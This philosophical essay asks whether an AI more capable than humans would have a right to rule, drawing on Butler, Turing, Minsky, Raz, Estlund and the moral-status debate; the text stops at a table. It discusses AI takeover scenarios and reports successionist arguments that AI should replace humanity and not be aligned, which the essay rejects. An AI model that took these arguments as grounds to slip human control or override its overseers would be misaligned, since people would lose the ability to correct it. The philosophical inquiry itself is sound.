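# Would a superior AI have the right to rule, and which AI catastrophes need no superiority?

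## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as reading an X-ray, translating a letter or choosing a chess move. Machines already do some of this work better than the people who built them, and writers have speculated since the nineteenth century about what would happen if machines did most of it better. One common line of thought is that the machine is better than we are, so it will rule us, and so it has the right to rule us. Few people defend this explicitly. More often, a writer starts by discussing intelligence and ends by discussing masters and servants, with little argument in between.

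The inference from superiority to a right to rule takes three steps, from being superior to being powerful, from being powerful to ruling, and from ruling to ruling rightfully. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A brilliant program that nobody consults has no effect on the outside world, so superiority does not bring power by itself. A hospital's electricians have the power to close the building, but they do not run it. And many rulers have held a country firmly without any right to it.

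The later steps can also hold without the earlier ones. A mediocre program can end up in charge because it is cheap, and a government in exile may keep its right to rule after losing every means of ruling. The distinction matters because people often offer evidence for one step as if it supported another. A test score supports a claim of superiority, but it isn't evidence of who controls the off switch, and neither the score nor control of the switch establishes whom people ought to obey.

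### A hospital program and the words for it

Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic program. For a year the doctors compare its answers with diagnoses that later tests or surgery confirmed. The program is right in 92 of every 100 cases, while the doctors are right in 85. Superiority here means doing better than humans by some stated measure, in this case the share of correct diagnoses. Being superior in this sense doesn't settle whether the program has any worth of its own, can affect anyone or has any rights, or how well it would break bad news to a family. A program can also be superior without being a superintelligence, which would be something much larger. The philosopher Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Nick Bostrom's standard definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

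The program's record gives it theoretical authority, which is expertise that gives others a reason to believe what the expert says. If the program finds that a patient has early kidney disease, she has good reason to believe it, but she doesn't yet have a duty to act on the finding. The program could give her that duty only if it had practical authority, which is a right to direct others that gives them a duty to comply. A judge has practical authority over the parties to a case, but even an excellent radiologist doesn't have it over a patient.

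In the second year, the doctors stop arguing with the program because it is usually right, the ward is busy, and disagreeing requires a form and a phone call. Nobody has changed a rule, but the program now has de facto authority, meaning that people obey it or accept it as an authority, rightly or not. It also has power, meaning an ability to shape what happens to others, because its output now determines who goes to surgery. That power may really belong to the company that can rewrite the software overnight, a possibility that is easy to miss when everybody on the ward speaks of "the AI" as a single actor.

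In the third year, the hospital's board connects the program to the pharmacy and the operating list. Its outputs are now orders that no one on the ward can overrule. The program has dominance, which means actual control over others. If the board can still disconnect the program, the board has ultimate control, and the program dominates only the patients and the staff.

Domination is something else, though the two words look alike. The term comes from republican philosophy, which takes freedom to mean having no master. A person is dominated when she is subject to a power that could interfere with her at will, even if it never does. The patients might get excellent care every day of the third year and still be dominated, if the program's settings were their only protection from bad care. Sparrow makes this point about a future superintelligence by comparing people under it to pets, which are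 still owned even when their owners are kind.

Whether the program has a right to give its orders is a question about legitimacy, the rightfulness of ruling as distinct from ruling successfully or being popular. The word causes much confusion because political scientists who follow the sociologist Max Weber use it differently. They call a regime legitimate when its subjects regard its claim to rule as valid, which a survey could measure. If nine in ten patients were content with the program, it would have legitimacy in Weber's sense. For a moral philosopher, the survey would be one piece of evidence at most, since contented people can be wrong about who has a right to command them.

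Philosophers have long disputed what else legitimacy requires. John Locke held in the seventeenth century that legitimate government requires the consent of the governed, and David Hume replied in the eighteenth that nobody had ever actually given it. Most moral philosophers think that legitimate authority brings a duty to obey, which ties legitimacy closely to practical authority, though some treat the two questions separately. The board's decision can make a nurse answerable for ignoring an order, but she then owes that duty to her employer. It is much less clear that the decision gives the patient a duty to anyone.

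Some people would reply that the question rests on a category error, which means ascribing to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have. They would say that a program can no more have a right to our obedience than a thermostat can. They may well be correct, but their objection would block only the last step of the inference. A thermostat controls the heating without having any rights, and the patients in the third year would still be taking whatever the program ordered.

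### Butler, Turing and Minsky

The inference from superiority to rule is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published a satirical letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. Butler asks what sort of creature will succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth" and answers that people are building it. He predicts that they will find themselves "the inferior race", with less power and less self-control than the machines. Man will become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and will probably be better off "under the beneficent rule of the machines" than in his present wild state. Within about a page, the letter links superiority to power, rule and moral excellence.

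The letter in The Press is more careful than this summary suggests. Butler compares the machines' self-regulating power to human intellect, but he attributes their daily progress towards "real supremacy" to human dependence, as more people each day spend their lives tending and improving them. Machines also depend on people to build and repair them, and Butler gives this as the reason to expect the machines to treat people kindly. Even in the satire, though, this kindness does not give the machines a right to rule. Cellarius ends by demanding war to the death against every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

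Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, took up Butler's idea and credited him. In a talk of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he supposed that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and inferred that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. This was a prediction, and Turing made no claim that the machines would have a right to rule. He gave only thin support for the step from outstripping us to taking control, saying that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. In a BBC broadcast of May 1951, he distinguished superiority from control. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, say by switching off the power at strategic moments, they would as a species "feel greatly humbled". Scholars still disagree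 about how much he was joking.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, is credited with the most quotable version, though the journalist who reported it may have supplied the words. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, has Minsky saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow introduces the line as an answer to a question about humanity's future relationship with computers. Its context in the magazine is narrower, as it follows a passage about a computer that directs the nation's economy or its nuclear defences and comes to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. When asked why nobody would simply unplug such a system, Minsky reportedly said it would be like cutting off a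 country's food supply. Here again, much of the danger that readers tend to attribute to a computer's intelligence comes from people's dependence on it. Darrach also wrote that doctors were already beginning to rely on computer diagnosis, so the second year of the hospital example was at least imaginable in 1970.

It is unclear how much of this Minsky said. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation, lists many reasons to distrust the article. The article misspells the robot's name and calls Turing "Ronald". By one historian's account, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations the article attributed to him, and he later said that the most famous one, a forecast of human-level machine intelligence within three to eight years, was made up. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking for a copy of the rebuttal. Without it, we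 can't tell whether Minsky also denied the line about pets, so it seems safest to treat that line as something *Life* attributed to him.

### What "dominated by AI" can mean

Butler's "supremacy", Turing's "control" and the modern phrase "a future dominated by AI" are all vague about degree. Vinding points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that the last phrase can mean anything from AI being mostly in power to AI being absolutely in power, and that these are very far apart. One could reasonably call a democratic government "mostly in power" in its country, while even North Korea's government, on a strict reading, falls well short of being absolutely in power.

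Vinding separates how much power the AI has from how it exercises that power, for instance through something like democratic procedure or by decree. Both vary along this range. In the hospital, a program that settles four diagnoses in five makes a large share of the decisions, but it has very little control if a doctor is free to overrule each of them. A program that decides only who gets the scarce intensive-care beds has a great deal of control, despite its small share, if no one can appeal its decisions or switch it off. Someone who forecasts that AI will make most medical decisions by a certain date has described its share of the decisions but not its control over them.

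The kind of AI also matters. The phrase "dominated by AI" covers machine-learning software, brain emulations (working copies of human brains in software), and people who add implants and other improvements until most of their intelligence is artificial. Rule by the last group would be rule by our altered descendants, and the charge of category error, however strong it is against a diagnostic program, would have very little force against them. Different kinds of AI might also hold different degrees of power in different places. Domination by AI need not be sudden or concentrated. AI could come to hold most of the power over several centuries, spread across a great many systems in the way that economic power is spread across firms.

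### AI as an instrument of harm

Many of the disasters people fear from AI do not require it to rule anyone. Suppose that in the hospital's first year, when the program has no authority over anybody, a technician installs a software update in the drug pumps that confuses milligrams with micrograms, and patients die overnight. Or suppose that an employee with a grudge uses a capable chemistry program to help him poison the water supply. The pump software is not superior to anyone at anything that matters. The employee could poison the water whether the chemistry program is better than most chemists or only handier than a textbook. The scale of the harm depends on what the software is connected to and who is using it.

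A catastrophic risk here is a risk of death or destruction on the scale of a mass-casualty disaster or worse. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) ranks two dangers ahead of superintelligence: "savant" software, which far outdoes people in only a few domains, and the "peripheral systems" through which any intelligence acts on the world, such as weapons and laboratories. One can reject this ranking and still accept the more modest claim that these dangers exist whether or not a superintelligence ever does.

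These catastrophes also don't depend on whether a machine could have a right to rule. If philosophers settled that question tomorrow, either way, the fault in the pumps and the man with the grudge would still be there. Likewise, the hospital could make its program perfectly safe and still have no right to give it the final say over patients. The two questions are connected in one practical way. When the board took away the ward's ability to countermand an order, it settled a question of control, but it also removed the person most likely to notice that the dose was a thousand times too high.

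## Superior at what, and judged by whom

The hospital program beat the doctors by 92 cases to 85 when the measure was correct diagnoses. The doctors might have won if the hospital had counted how many frightened patients came back for treatment. Every claim of superiority depends on a choice of what to measure. Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence does too, because it covers virtually all domains "of interest", and people decide which domains interest them. For example, a dog can follow an hours-old scent across a ploughed field and a human can't, but hardly anyone would call this a gap in human intelligence.

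Other definitions list the tasks differently. The philosopher Shannon Vallor quotes two of them in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls an AI superhuman if it "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", which leaves open what counts as a task. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". By that measure, skill with children counts when a nanny is paid for it but not when a grandmother uses it unpaid.

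### One model, two scores

Even when people agree on a domain, the verdict can depend on how the test is designed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that humans can solve all of them. In September 2026 it tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in two set-ups and published both scores on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other.

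The model was the same both times, so the difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own model. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed the record of long games. The choice of harness mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning effort set to none scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

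ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. For comparing AI with people, though, there is a case for using the higher score. A human player remembers the previous move without writing it down, and a test that took this ability away would be an odd way to test a human.

The verdict also depends on what the testers count. In the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That median is a fairly demanding standard because it covers only people who finished the level. In a comment on OpenAI's launch page for Astra, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described the result as effectively human parity on the benchmark. The humans were much cheaper, however. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, while a single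 run of Astra through the test set cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

The scores still show a very large improvement. TNW admits that its early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older model's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. But the improvement is at games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize itself says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

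### What "superhuman" leaves out

Vallor would object to the word "superhuman" no matter how well the test was designed. She argues that it means human, but more so. Superman can fly, but he also loves, grieves and doubts more intensely than we do. Nobody calls cheetahs or aeroplanes superhuman, though both are faster than any person. In her view, people who call a system superhuman because it performs tasks better than we do have substituted task performance for human intelligence without saying so. If beating people at a task were enough, she adds, the British computer Colossus would have been superhuman in the Second World War, because it broke codes faster than people could.

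Vallor put the objection to Bengio at a conference in September 2023. He asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform any computation that a brain performs. He seems to me to be right that silicon could perhaps one day do everything a brain does, but Vallor was asking about the systems people were already calling superhuman. Her argument also has a weakness, because she treats it as obvious that an AI tool is "dark inside", with no experience of any kind. A reader who is less sure of that will be less sure that "superhuman" is the wrong word.

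A measure that humans invented can still record a real difference in ability. Mont Blanc was higher than Snowdon before anyone invented the metre. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, grants that there is no single indisputable measure of intelligence, but compares AI to a submarine, which doesn't paddle its fins but goes faster than any fish. Vallor could accept this, since she never denies that the cheetah is faster, but she resists treating a difference in speed as a difference in rank.

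Scores alone can't tell us whether a program that is better than a doctor at diagnosis but worse at comforting people is better overall. We also have to decide how much each skill matters. Bostrom's definition mostly avoids this problem by requiring superiority in virtually all domains, because something that is better at everything ranks first however the skills are weighted. But "virtually" allows a few exceptions, and a person who had to live under the machine might care most about one of them.

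### The argument from animals

Suppose that a machine did come first by any reasonable weighting. The usual way to get from there to a right to rule is by comparison with animals, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humans are entitled to rule other animals.
2. Their greater intelligence is what entitles them.
3. AI will one day exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed other animals.
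4. So AI will be entitled to rule humans.

Philosophers have mostly used arguments of this kind for the opposite purpose. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, describes a version in which immensely advanced aliens called Gorgons land on Earth. To them, our finest cities are ant mounds and our art is as dull as a blank wall. The story is a classic argument against animal research. The reader will presumably refuse to let the Gorgons experiment on people, and must then explain why people may experiment on monkeys. A reader who can't explain it would naturally give up the claim that intelligence entitles anyone to experiment on others.

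Intelligence explains human control over animals, since people can build fences and traps and cows can't. The computer scientist Stuart Russell draws on this in what he calls the gorilla problem. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans, and the gorillas' survival now depends on what humans choose to do. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their own future after making something much more intelligent than themselves. His question concerns only power, because the gorillas would be in the same trouble whether humans had a right to their position or had simply taken it. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock similarly suggests that within 200 years we might seem like ants to a superintelligence, which could dispose of us without meaning to. A superintelligence that did this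 by accident wouldn't be exercising a right.

The claim that intelligence also justifies the control is much more doubtful. A professor of physics has no right to direct the life of a less clever neighbour, so extra intelligence doesn't justify rule among humans. Perhaps it does between species, but the main accounts of whether and why animals count for less than humans give the argument little support. Peter Singer and other critics of speciesism (bias in favour of one's own species) hold that comparable interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species. If they are right, much of what humans do to animals is wrong, and a machine that treated humans the same way would be wrong too.

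Many other philosophers think humans have a special standing because they can reason about what to do and hold each other to account. On this view, every ordinary adult has a standing that a sheep lacks, and keeps it when something cleverer arrives. Bernard Williams makes this point in *The Human Prejudice* against Robert Nozick, who had argued that if we may eat animals less smart than ourselves, then sufficiently smart visitors may eat us. Williams replies that a meat-eater may care about the animals' absolute level of understanding rather than how far below us they are.

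The argument is stronger if moral importance keeps rising with mental capacity and never levels off. *Science and Speciesism* lists Shelly Kagan with Williams among the few ethicists who defend some version of speciesism. Kagan argues that animals count, but that those with less developed minds count for less than people do. This raises the question of whether greater minds would count for more.

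### Could a cleverer being count for more than a person?

The debate about human enhancement, which began with drugs, genes and implants, has examined this question in some detail. It centers on moral status, meaning how much a being counts in its own right. Two beings can be treated differently and still have the same status. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) says that a being's status rises only when it becomes due a kind of consideration that it wasn't due before. This might happen if scientists gave chimpanzees the practical reasoning of adult humans. The chimpanzees would then have human rights, if practical reasoning is the basis of those rights.

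Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than a person. *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) treats personhood as a threshold. Any being with the capacity for practical reasoning and mutual accountability meets it, and being better at using that capacity does not raise its status. Otherwise we would have to rank people by how well they reason, which almost nobody is willing to do. On this view, an enhanced person would be more capable but would have the same moral status as everyone else.

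Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, thinks this conclusion is premature, and borrows a distinction from Thomas Douglas. Above a strong threshold, no improvement affects moral status, whereas above a weak one, moderate improvements don't but very large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students of quite different abilities all belong in the intermediate class, but that doesn't show there is no advanced class. Likewise, we would expect all existing people to have equal status under either kind of threshold, because no existing person is far enough above the others to test which kind it is.

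It is still hard to see what a higher status would consist of, because if persons already have rights that nobody may violate, there seems to be nothing left to add. Jeff McMahan answers that even persons aren't absolutely inviolable. Most people would accept sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear plant if nothing else could stop the reactor from destroying a town. If it is right to sacrifice one innocent person to save some very large number of others, a being of higher status might be one that it would be wrong to sacrifice even to save that many humans.

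McMahan's example shows that the idea makes sense, but not that any being would fit it. Agar argues that if a higher status depends on a mental capacity we lack, we shouldn't expect to be able to describe it, any more than someone who can't follow a proof can explain why it works. He concludes that we should defer to sincere beings with better minds, as he himself defers to mathematicians who say that 0.999 recurring equals 1. He also thinks these beings would probably conclude that they had a higher status than ours. His reason is that we already recognise three levels (rocks, which count for nothing, then sentient animals, then persons), and it would be surprising if the unlimited range of possible minds above us contained no fourth.

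I find this induction weak, and Agar claims only moderate strength for it. It rests on only three cases and, more importantly, each step up in his series adds a new kind of capacity. Animals can suffer, unlike rocks, and persons can give and ask for reasons, unlike sheep. The series gives us some reason to think that a new kind of capacity could bring a new status, but little reason to think that more of an existing one would. The comparison with mathematics is also too favorable to the superior beings. A mathematician gains nothing if we believe that 0.999 recurring equals 1, while a being that tells us it counts for more than we do stands to gain if we believe it.

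If Agar is right, post-persons (his name for beings above us in moral status) might be entitled to experiment on humans, just as humans experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. He concludes that we should avoid creating them. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), Douglas is sympathetic to the claim that such beings are possible but rejects the conclusion that creating them would be wrong. He also argues, in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), that Buchanan's response to worries of this kind fails. I don't think anyone has settled whether a greater mind could have a higher moral status.

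Even if a machine had higher moral status than humans, it would not follow that it had a right to command them. Its status might give it a stronger claim to be rescued from a burning building and stronger protection against being sacrificed, but that is different from being owed obedience. Inequality often comes without authority. Most people think that a shepherd counts for more than a sheep, but the sheep has no duty to go where the shepherd wants. Authority also often holds between equals, as when a referee sends off a player who counts for exactly as much as the referee does.

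At most, then, the argument from animals would give a machine permission to use us, which would be frightening enough. Agar holds that if post-persons sacrificed humans for good reason, those humans could not complain about that decision, only about the earlier choice to create post-persons. Even so, it's hard to see why a human would have a duty to submit to experiments.

### Humanity's heirs

Some people think that machines may surpass and replace us, and that we should be glad of it. The best-known image for this view comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines our "mind children" in 1988. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, takes a similar view. In IBM's interview *According to the man who taught AI to learn, human-level intelligence is closer than you think*, published in Japanese,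 he says we should think of AI systems as children, not as tools or slaves. We guide and teach children, but we don't treat them as machines to keep under control, and they eventually become independent. He also warns that treating AI as an enemy could help make it one.

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton explained why he expects a succession. He argued that no single body speaks for humanity or could coordinate it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. One can doubt any of these steps. If they all hold, machines or augmented humans will probably end up in charge, as Turing predicted with less explanation, but it doesn't follow that anyone would owe them obedience.

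Other successionists make a stronger moral claim. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition of the group as people who see AI as "our rightful heir". They believe that because AIs could become our moral superiors, it would be wrong to keep them down or even to align them with human values, and that we should hand over the world even if we then die out. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who once believed something like this but no longer does, attributes to Dan Faggella the view that humans are morally obliged to create a better species and then make way for it.

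These people have a stronger case than their critics usually allow. If a mind could run on silicon, it is hard to explain why discovery or friendship should be worth less there than in a brain. Few of us think that present-day humans must be the final form of intelligent life. And most people would be pleased to learn that their distant descendants will be wiser and kinder than they are, even if they look nothing alike.

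However, the comparison with children doesn't justify handing over power to AI. Grown-up children are free of their parents' control, but they don't gain a right to run their parents' lives, even if they are cleverer. If AI systems were like our children, that would be a reason for us to let them go their own way and for them to let us do the same. The word "heir" has a similar problem, because people inherit through a will or a family tie, and intelligence alone doesn't give a stranger a claim.

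Torres objects to the label for another reason. Many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to take over from our species, provided the posthumans are altered versions of themselves. Torres thinks journalists who write only about successionists miss this much larger group. Other people expect AI rule without welcoming it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with someone at a large AI laboratory who said that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and it was still better than everyone dying. He may be right about the odds, but preferring AI rule to death doesn't give the AI a right to rule, just as handing over a wallet to avoid being shot doesn't give the robber a right to it.

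### Williams and the benevolent managers

Faggella's duty to step aside makes sense only if it is better for the world to contain a superior species than to contain us, and it isn't obvious from whose point of view this could be better. Williams argues that there is no such point of view, since nothing is important or unimportant to the universe. Human beings matter more to us than other creatures do, and we can say so without claiming that they matter more in the scheme of things. If someone replies that intelligence or self-awareness is what really matters, Williams asks why those properties should count when being human does not. We value them, but we value human beings too. He thinks anyone who says it is simply better for the world to contain intelligence is imagining that our own abilities are "being cheered on by the universe".

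He tests this with a story about aliens who are reasonable, benevolent and moderately good-looking, and who have been much more successful than we have at running peaceful societies. They have found that these societies do need to be run, because too much cultural independence leads to instability. So they will painlessly remove our prejudices, along with as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary. Williams imagines humanity splitting into collaborators and resisters. The resisters appeal to loyalty to their own species, and he thinks we already rely on this ethical idea, for instance when we rush to save people from a fire knowing only that they are human.

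Williams then makes the story harder for the collaborators by supposing that the aliens conclude, after careful and fair-minded study, that our prejudices can't be cured and that this part of the universe would be better without us. Someone who has agreed to treat every human attachment as a bias to correct might have to accept this too, since any reluctance could be one more self-serving prejudice. At that point, Williams says, the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

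The obvious objection is that racists can ask the same question. Julian Savulescu raises it, and argues that species membership is an arbitrary biological fact about chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by saying that the relevant idea of a human being is the everyday one, which is much older than genetics and already carries moral weight. If half of our neighbours turned out to be made of silicon, we would still treat them as our own kind. This answers the claim about chromosomes but doesn't fully answer the comparison with racism, because a racist also has an everyday idea of who counts as one of "us".

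Williams has a better answer to the racist, though it may not help him with AI. He argues that a white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat black people is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. With animals, Williams says, that is the only question, because they can't ask for a justification or dispute one. His aliens can do both, and a machine that could too, and meant it, would challenge loyalty to our species in a way no animal has.

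I also think the resisters can appeal to more than loyalty. They could tell the aliens that no one should run the lives of creatures able to run their own, a principle the aliens might accept if something still wiser turned up to manage them. Williams leaves some room for this argument, since he says that principles we shared with the aliens wouldn't necessarily favour the collaborators. The aliens' case for being in charge rests on their long experience of governing well, so they don't need to claim that they count for more than we do.

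## Whether knowing better gives a right to command

The case that Williams's aliens make for governing is much older than AI. Political philosophers call rule by those who know more epistocracy, and the basic argument for it is short:

1. Political questions have better and worse answers.
2. Some people know the better answers more reliably than others do.
3. Those who know better ought to rule.
4. So those people ought to rule.

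The argument works in the same way, or fails in the same way, if a machine takes the place of "some people".

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship on which the sailors fight over the helm although none of them has studied navigation. They dismiss the one person who understands the stars as a useless stargazer. Plato concludes that cities will have no relief from their troubles until philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers.

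John Stuart Mill drew a weaker conclusion in 1861, that knowing better entitles a person to a larger say but not to rule alone. He wanted almost every adult to have a vote, but proposed extra votes for people with more education or more demanding occupations. Anyone, however poor, could earn the extra votes by passing an examination. He held that the educated must never have enough of them to outvote everybody else combined.

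Jason Brennan is the best-known living defender of epistocracy. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, summarises his case as the claim that voters' demonstrated incompetence justifies restricting political participation, and adds that a superintelligent ruler would take this argument to its logical extreme. But Brennan's reasoning is a little more cautious than the numbered argument. He starts from juries. A defendant has a serious complaint if the jurors slept through the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar complaint against an ignorant electorate. If he is right, ignorant people shouldn't have power over others. It takes a further argument to show who should have it, just as throwing out a bad verdict doesn't settle who should rehear the case.

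### Dahl's guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by the wise "guardianship" and argued against it in much of *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). His main target was the claim that some people know better. To govern well, the guardians would need technical knowledge, an understanding of what is good for people, and enough virtue to act on it. Rost reports that Dahl thought these demands practically impossible to meet and held that no identifiable group had ever shown that it met them. For example, an economist may know how a tariff will affect the price of steel, but she has no special knowledge of how many steelworkers' jobs a cheaper car is worth, and owning shares in a steel company might bias her.

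A machine could weaken this reply, because Dahl relied on facts about human beings. Human experts each know a great deal about a few things, so a government of experts still needs someone to choose between them. A system that forecast the effects of tariffs, vaccines and prison sentences better than any specialist would not have that limitation.

The rest of Dahl's reply holds up better. Knowledge doesn't guarantee virtue, since a con man can understand his victim's interests perfectly well. Evidence is also a problem. Anyone can check the forecast against later steel prices, but no later event shows how many jobs the cheaper car was worth. The hospital could likewise check its program's diagnoses, but it couldn't check a program's choice between spending money on hip replacements and spending it on premature babies. A machine might therefore have the wisdom to rule while nobody, including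 its builders, had good evidence that it did.

Dahl also valued self-government because he thought people learn to act responsibly by making decisions together and living with the results. A wiser guardian wouldn't make up for the loss of that practice, and might make the loss worse by giving people less reason to try.

### "Who made you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some answers are better than others and that some people know better which they are. But he denies that this knowledge gives them the right to rule, and calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a dietitian who sees a stranger order a doughnut probably knows better than he does what he should eat. She can advise him, but she has no right to take away his plate.

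A defender of epistocracy has a good reply to the doughnut example. The stranger's decision applies only to himself, whereas a country can have only one tariff on steel. Somebody has to set it for everyone, and the defender thinks it should be the person who understands tariffs.

Estlund answers that any justification for ruling others must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, so a bigot doesn't get a veto, but that still leaves many people who reasonably disagree with each other, including about who is wise. Mill, for example, proposed giving extra votes to graduates. Someone could reasonably worry that graduates share unmeasured biases that would do more harm than their education does good. Estlund doesn't have to show that this worry is correct, only that a qualified person could have it.

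His argument therefore depends on how obvious a machine's superiority becomes. No reasonable person denies that the best chess programs beat the best human players. Suppose that an AI had advised governments for fifty years, and that those which ignored its advice had regularly regretted it. Denying that it knew better might begin to seem like denying the chess results, and Estlund's requirement would no longer protect that objection. People could still accept that the machine was an expert but refuse to have it as a ruler. A Catholic, a libertarian and a socialist would each want to know what it was trying to achieve. But much now depends on the word "qualified", because whoever decides which views are qualified also decides whose objections count.

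Daniel Viehoff has tried to do without this requirement. According to Rost, he reaches Estlund's conclusion on different grounds, and shows that one can reject the claim that expertise warrants political authority without being sceptical about expertise. This matters more for AI than it did for Plato's philosophers, because if the only objection to rule by the wise were that wise people are hard to find, building a wise machine would remove it.

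Hélène Landemore challenges epistocrats on their own terms by arguing that democracy produces better answers. She holds that a group of people who think in different ways can outperform individual experts, however capable. Part of her argument is arithmetic that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Suppose that each member of a group gets 70% of yes/no questions right, and that members make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 78% of the time in a group of three, about 84% in a group of five, and about 90% in a group of nine. Landemore particularly emphasizes differences in how people approach a problem. A nurse and a lawyer working on the same problem will usually get stuck at different points, so each can help the other.

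Real voters fall short of this, because people who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes. Rost's further doubt is that Landemore's argument assumes minds that share a basic design, so it doesn't show whether a crowd of humans would keep its advantage over a single mind of a very different kind. If anything, Landemore's reasoning seems to favour adding the machine to the group, since it would probably make different mistakes from the humans.

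### Authority as a service

The strongest argument that knowing better can give a right to command comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls Raz's theory the most prominent and influential account of legitimate authority. Raz begins by asking what obeying could do for the people who obey. He compares authority to advice, as Himma (2007) explains in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*. A person might take a friend's advice to avoid hurting her feelings, but the normal reason for taking advice is that it is likely to be good. Raz thinks the normal reason for accepting an authority is similar. He calls his theory the service conception because it treats authority as a service to those under it.

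The theory has four main parts, which the patient with early kidney disease can illustrate:

- The dependence thesis holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. If the program tells the patient to take a drug, it should be going by her health and her wishes, and the hospital's contract with the manufacturer shouldn't come into it.
- The normal justification thesis gives the test for having authority. The program normally passes if the patient is likely to do better at following the reasons that apply to her by accepting its directives as binding than by working out for herself what to do.
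- The pre-emption thesis concerns what happens once the program has spoken. Its directive replaces some of the reasons the patient would otherwise have weighed. She shouldn't put it on the scales as one more consideration beside them.
- The independence condition limits all this to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A program might predict the success of marriages better than the couples can, but people would still have good reason to choose their own husbands and wives.

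The pre-emption thesis probably sounds the strangest of the four. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates it with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. The board is supposed to have considered the members' reasons for and against slides before it made the rule, so a member who weighs those reasons again and then adds the rule to them is counting the same reasons twice. Raz compares this to a case that a court has already decided, which the parties may not bring again. The independence condition is easy to meet for a member who doesn't care about slides, but it might fail for one who cares a great deal about having a say in what the club allows.

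Raz's theory suits a machine well because it doesn't require an authority to be elected, to have anything in common with the people under it, or to have reasoning they can understand. If the program reliably helps the patient do what she already has reason to do, and the matter isn't one she should decide for herself, she may have a duty to follow its directives. The program's expertise alone gave her only a reason to believe its diagnosis, but Raz's theory could explain why she would also have a duty to act on it.

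### Ninety against seventy

A simple example shows why Raz thinks a directive should replace a person's own judgement. Suppose that you face 100 yes/no choices, such as whether to have a particular treatment. An AI is right about 90 of them and you are right about 70. Your mistakes are independent of the AI's, so your chance of being right is the same whether or not the AI is right. The cases then divide like this:

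| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 63 | 7 |
| You wrong | 27 | 3 |

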